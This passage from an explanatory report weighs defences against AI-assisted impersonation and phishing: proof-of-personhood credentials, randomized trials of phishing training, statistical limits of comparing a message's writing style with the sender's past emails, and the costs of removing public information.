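*Clear Human Web* (2026) compares several designs by what they verify. Some Apple devices can already skip the puzzles that websites use to block bots, but this shows only that the device is genuine. Other schemes verify that the user has something hard to get in large numbers, such as a subscription or a phone number. World, a private project, scans people's irises to establish that each person has enrolled only once. When a user visits a website, World's software sends a mathematical proof of enrolment that doesn't reveal who they are, along with a code specific to that site. The site can recognise a second account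 from the same person, but two sites can't match their codes to track someone across the web.

World says it has verified about 18 million people, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. "Personhood credentials" are a more general proposal, under which a trusted body would issue at most one credential to each person. According to *Clear Human Web*, they have not yet been deployed.

Such systems could make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts. They would do less against a small operation like the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment, whose researchers could have used their own credentials and let a model write the posts. People could also sell or lend their credentials. There doesn't seem to be any large-scale evidence yet that these systems reduce manipulation.

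To stop someone from opening an account in Brandt's name, a platform would have to check names, for example against a passport. Someone who writes under a pseudonym about an abusive former husband or an authoritarian government would then have to trust the platform with their real name, and anyone who hacked or subpoenaed the platform could learn it.

Biometric systems carry another risk, because nobody can replace an iris or a face after a leak. *BioBind* (2026) notes that World's face check runs on the user's own phone, while a draft design for rechecking a user's identity later would send raw biometrics to closed software in a protected part of a cloud server. Users would have to trust the people who built and run that server.

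### Training people to spot phishing

Employers that send staff simulated phishing often show a lesson to anyone who clicks, but the best evidence suggests this helps very little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 staff of UC San Diego Health to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. Over eight months and ten different messages, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

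For an organisation of that size, this comes to about 330 fewer clicks per message, but nearly 2,000 people still clicked on a typical message in the trial. The choice of message affected click rates far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a notice about an Outlook password and 31% on one about holiday policy. Staff who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

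One reason is that few people took the lessons. Only those who clicked saw a lesson, and more than half of the lessons lasted under ten seconds. Staff who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who didn't, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Each completed static lesson was associated with a higher chance of clicking.

An earlier trial that Ho and colleagues discuss followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found no benefit from training. A smaller study by the same team found that training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than emails that warned of consequences for failing. Perhaps most of the reduction comes from the reminder itself.

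*Breaking Bad Email Habits* raises the possibility that lessons can backfire. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After accounting for these, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

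Everybody who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click, but it does compare different lessons. Pages that explained how a message had exploited emotions or mental shortcuts, or told people how to report it, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked up the suspicious parts of the email made the increase slightly larger.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The share of employees who fell for simulated attacks dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of the year. But a fall over time is weak evidence that training works, because some messages are much more tempting than others. At UC San Diego Health, changing the message alone could have produced a drop several times as large.

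Teaching people to look for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing also prepares them poorly for text from a language model. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching people that accurate personal details don't make a message legitimate, and focusing on how to verify and report messages. They didn't test such a course.

Reporting has an advantage over avoiding clicks because a single report can protect everybody else. In Hydari and colleagues' data, staff reported 5.6% of messages. If 50 people receive the same attack and each reports it independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report is 94%. But if a forged note goes only to Tom, nobody else can report it.

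### Comparing a message with the sender's past writing

An email program could compare each message with the supposed sender's earlier ones and warn the recipient if the style looked wrong. People sometimes notice suspicious wording without such a tool. Meduza reports that the investigative journalist Christo Grozev received a phishing message on Signal in the name of a German journalist and noticed several expressions in the English text that are typical of Russian. The sender could have used a language model to remove them.

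Software would struggle at this length. In the test on blogs described earlier, the AUC was 0.96 when the software could pool five posts and 0.76 when it had one. A chat message is usually much shorter than a blog post, so 0.76 is generous. If the scores for genuine and false messages form bell curves of equal width, the software can set its threshold so that it makes both kinds of error equally often, at a rate of

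error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.76 gives an error rate of 31%, and 0.96 gives 11%.

Those errors become overwhelming in a real inbox. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. It estimates that roughly 15,000 malicious ones could still get through, or one in every 1,000 delivered. The table assumes, again generously, that all 15,000 impersonate someone whose past writing the software has.

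| Software | Forgeries caught | Honest emails flagged | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message to judge by | 10,350 (69%) | 4.6 million (31%) | About 450 |
| Five messages pooled | 13,350 (89%) | 1.6 million (11%) | About 120 |
| Imaginary, with 0.1% false alarms | 13,500 (90%) | 15,000 (0.1%) | About 1 |

If warnings were based on a single message, each of the 23,000 employees would get about 200 false warnings a month and a true one roughly every two months. Employees would soon stop reading the warnings. If only one in 100 of the malicious emails imitated a known person, there would be a hundredth as many true warnings and about the same number of false ones.

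These error rates come from genuine writing by other people. Prompted imitations may be easier to catch, and fine-tuned ones harder. The software might also flag legitimate emails that colleagues drafted with a chatbot.

Style comparison is more likely to help with a small number of risky messages. Suppose a company gets 1,000 payment requests a month and five are forged. The single-message software would flag about 311 requests, including three or four of the forgeries. Calling to verify about 311 requests picked at random would catch one or two. The comparison therefore helps if staff can't check every request, but it would still miss one or two forgeries, so a good match should never be a reason to skip a call.

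### Taking information down

Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the public information that outsiders can link to an email address. Their phishing trial gives mixed support for this. Personalisation was only possible for people with a public record, but those with the longest profiles clicked least. The trial compared different people, so it can't show what would happen if someone with a long record deleted half of it. Deleting it might make no difference, or it might reduce the model's errors by leaving fewer facts to mix up.

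Deleting posts is also a weak defence against imitation. A model imitated a person about as well when prompted with two samples of their writing as with ten, so a person would have to remove almost everything, including archived copies and quotations by other people. Deletion is more promising against attempts to link anonymous accounts, which worked far better on people who had posted more.

Some details are more useful to an attacker than others. A generic phishing message in a supervisor's name did unusually well, for example. Travel dates and the names of people who approve payments would be similarly useful, and many organisations could remove them from public pages without much loss. The Braunschweig system searched for people by email address, so replacing addresses with a contact form might have hindered it, though an attacker could search by name instead.

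Private messages deserve the same attention because someone who hijacks an account can read them all. The FBI and CISA suggest setting sensitive messages to delete automatically after a while, where record-keeping laws allow it, so that an attacker finds fewer facts and fewer samples of the owner's style.

Going further has drawbacks. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that universities and public bodies can't simply remove names, roles and addresses, because they have to be open about who does what and people need to reach them. A novelist who takes down her essays loses readers, and a researcher without a public page is harder for students and collaborators to find. If a department removes an official's name from its website, citizens have a harder time holding that official to account.

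The people with the most reason to withdraw from public view, such as journalists under surveillance by a hostile government, often need strangers to be able to contact them. A callback rule is far less of a burden for them, because it protects their colleagues without requiring anyone to stop writing in public.
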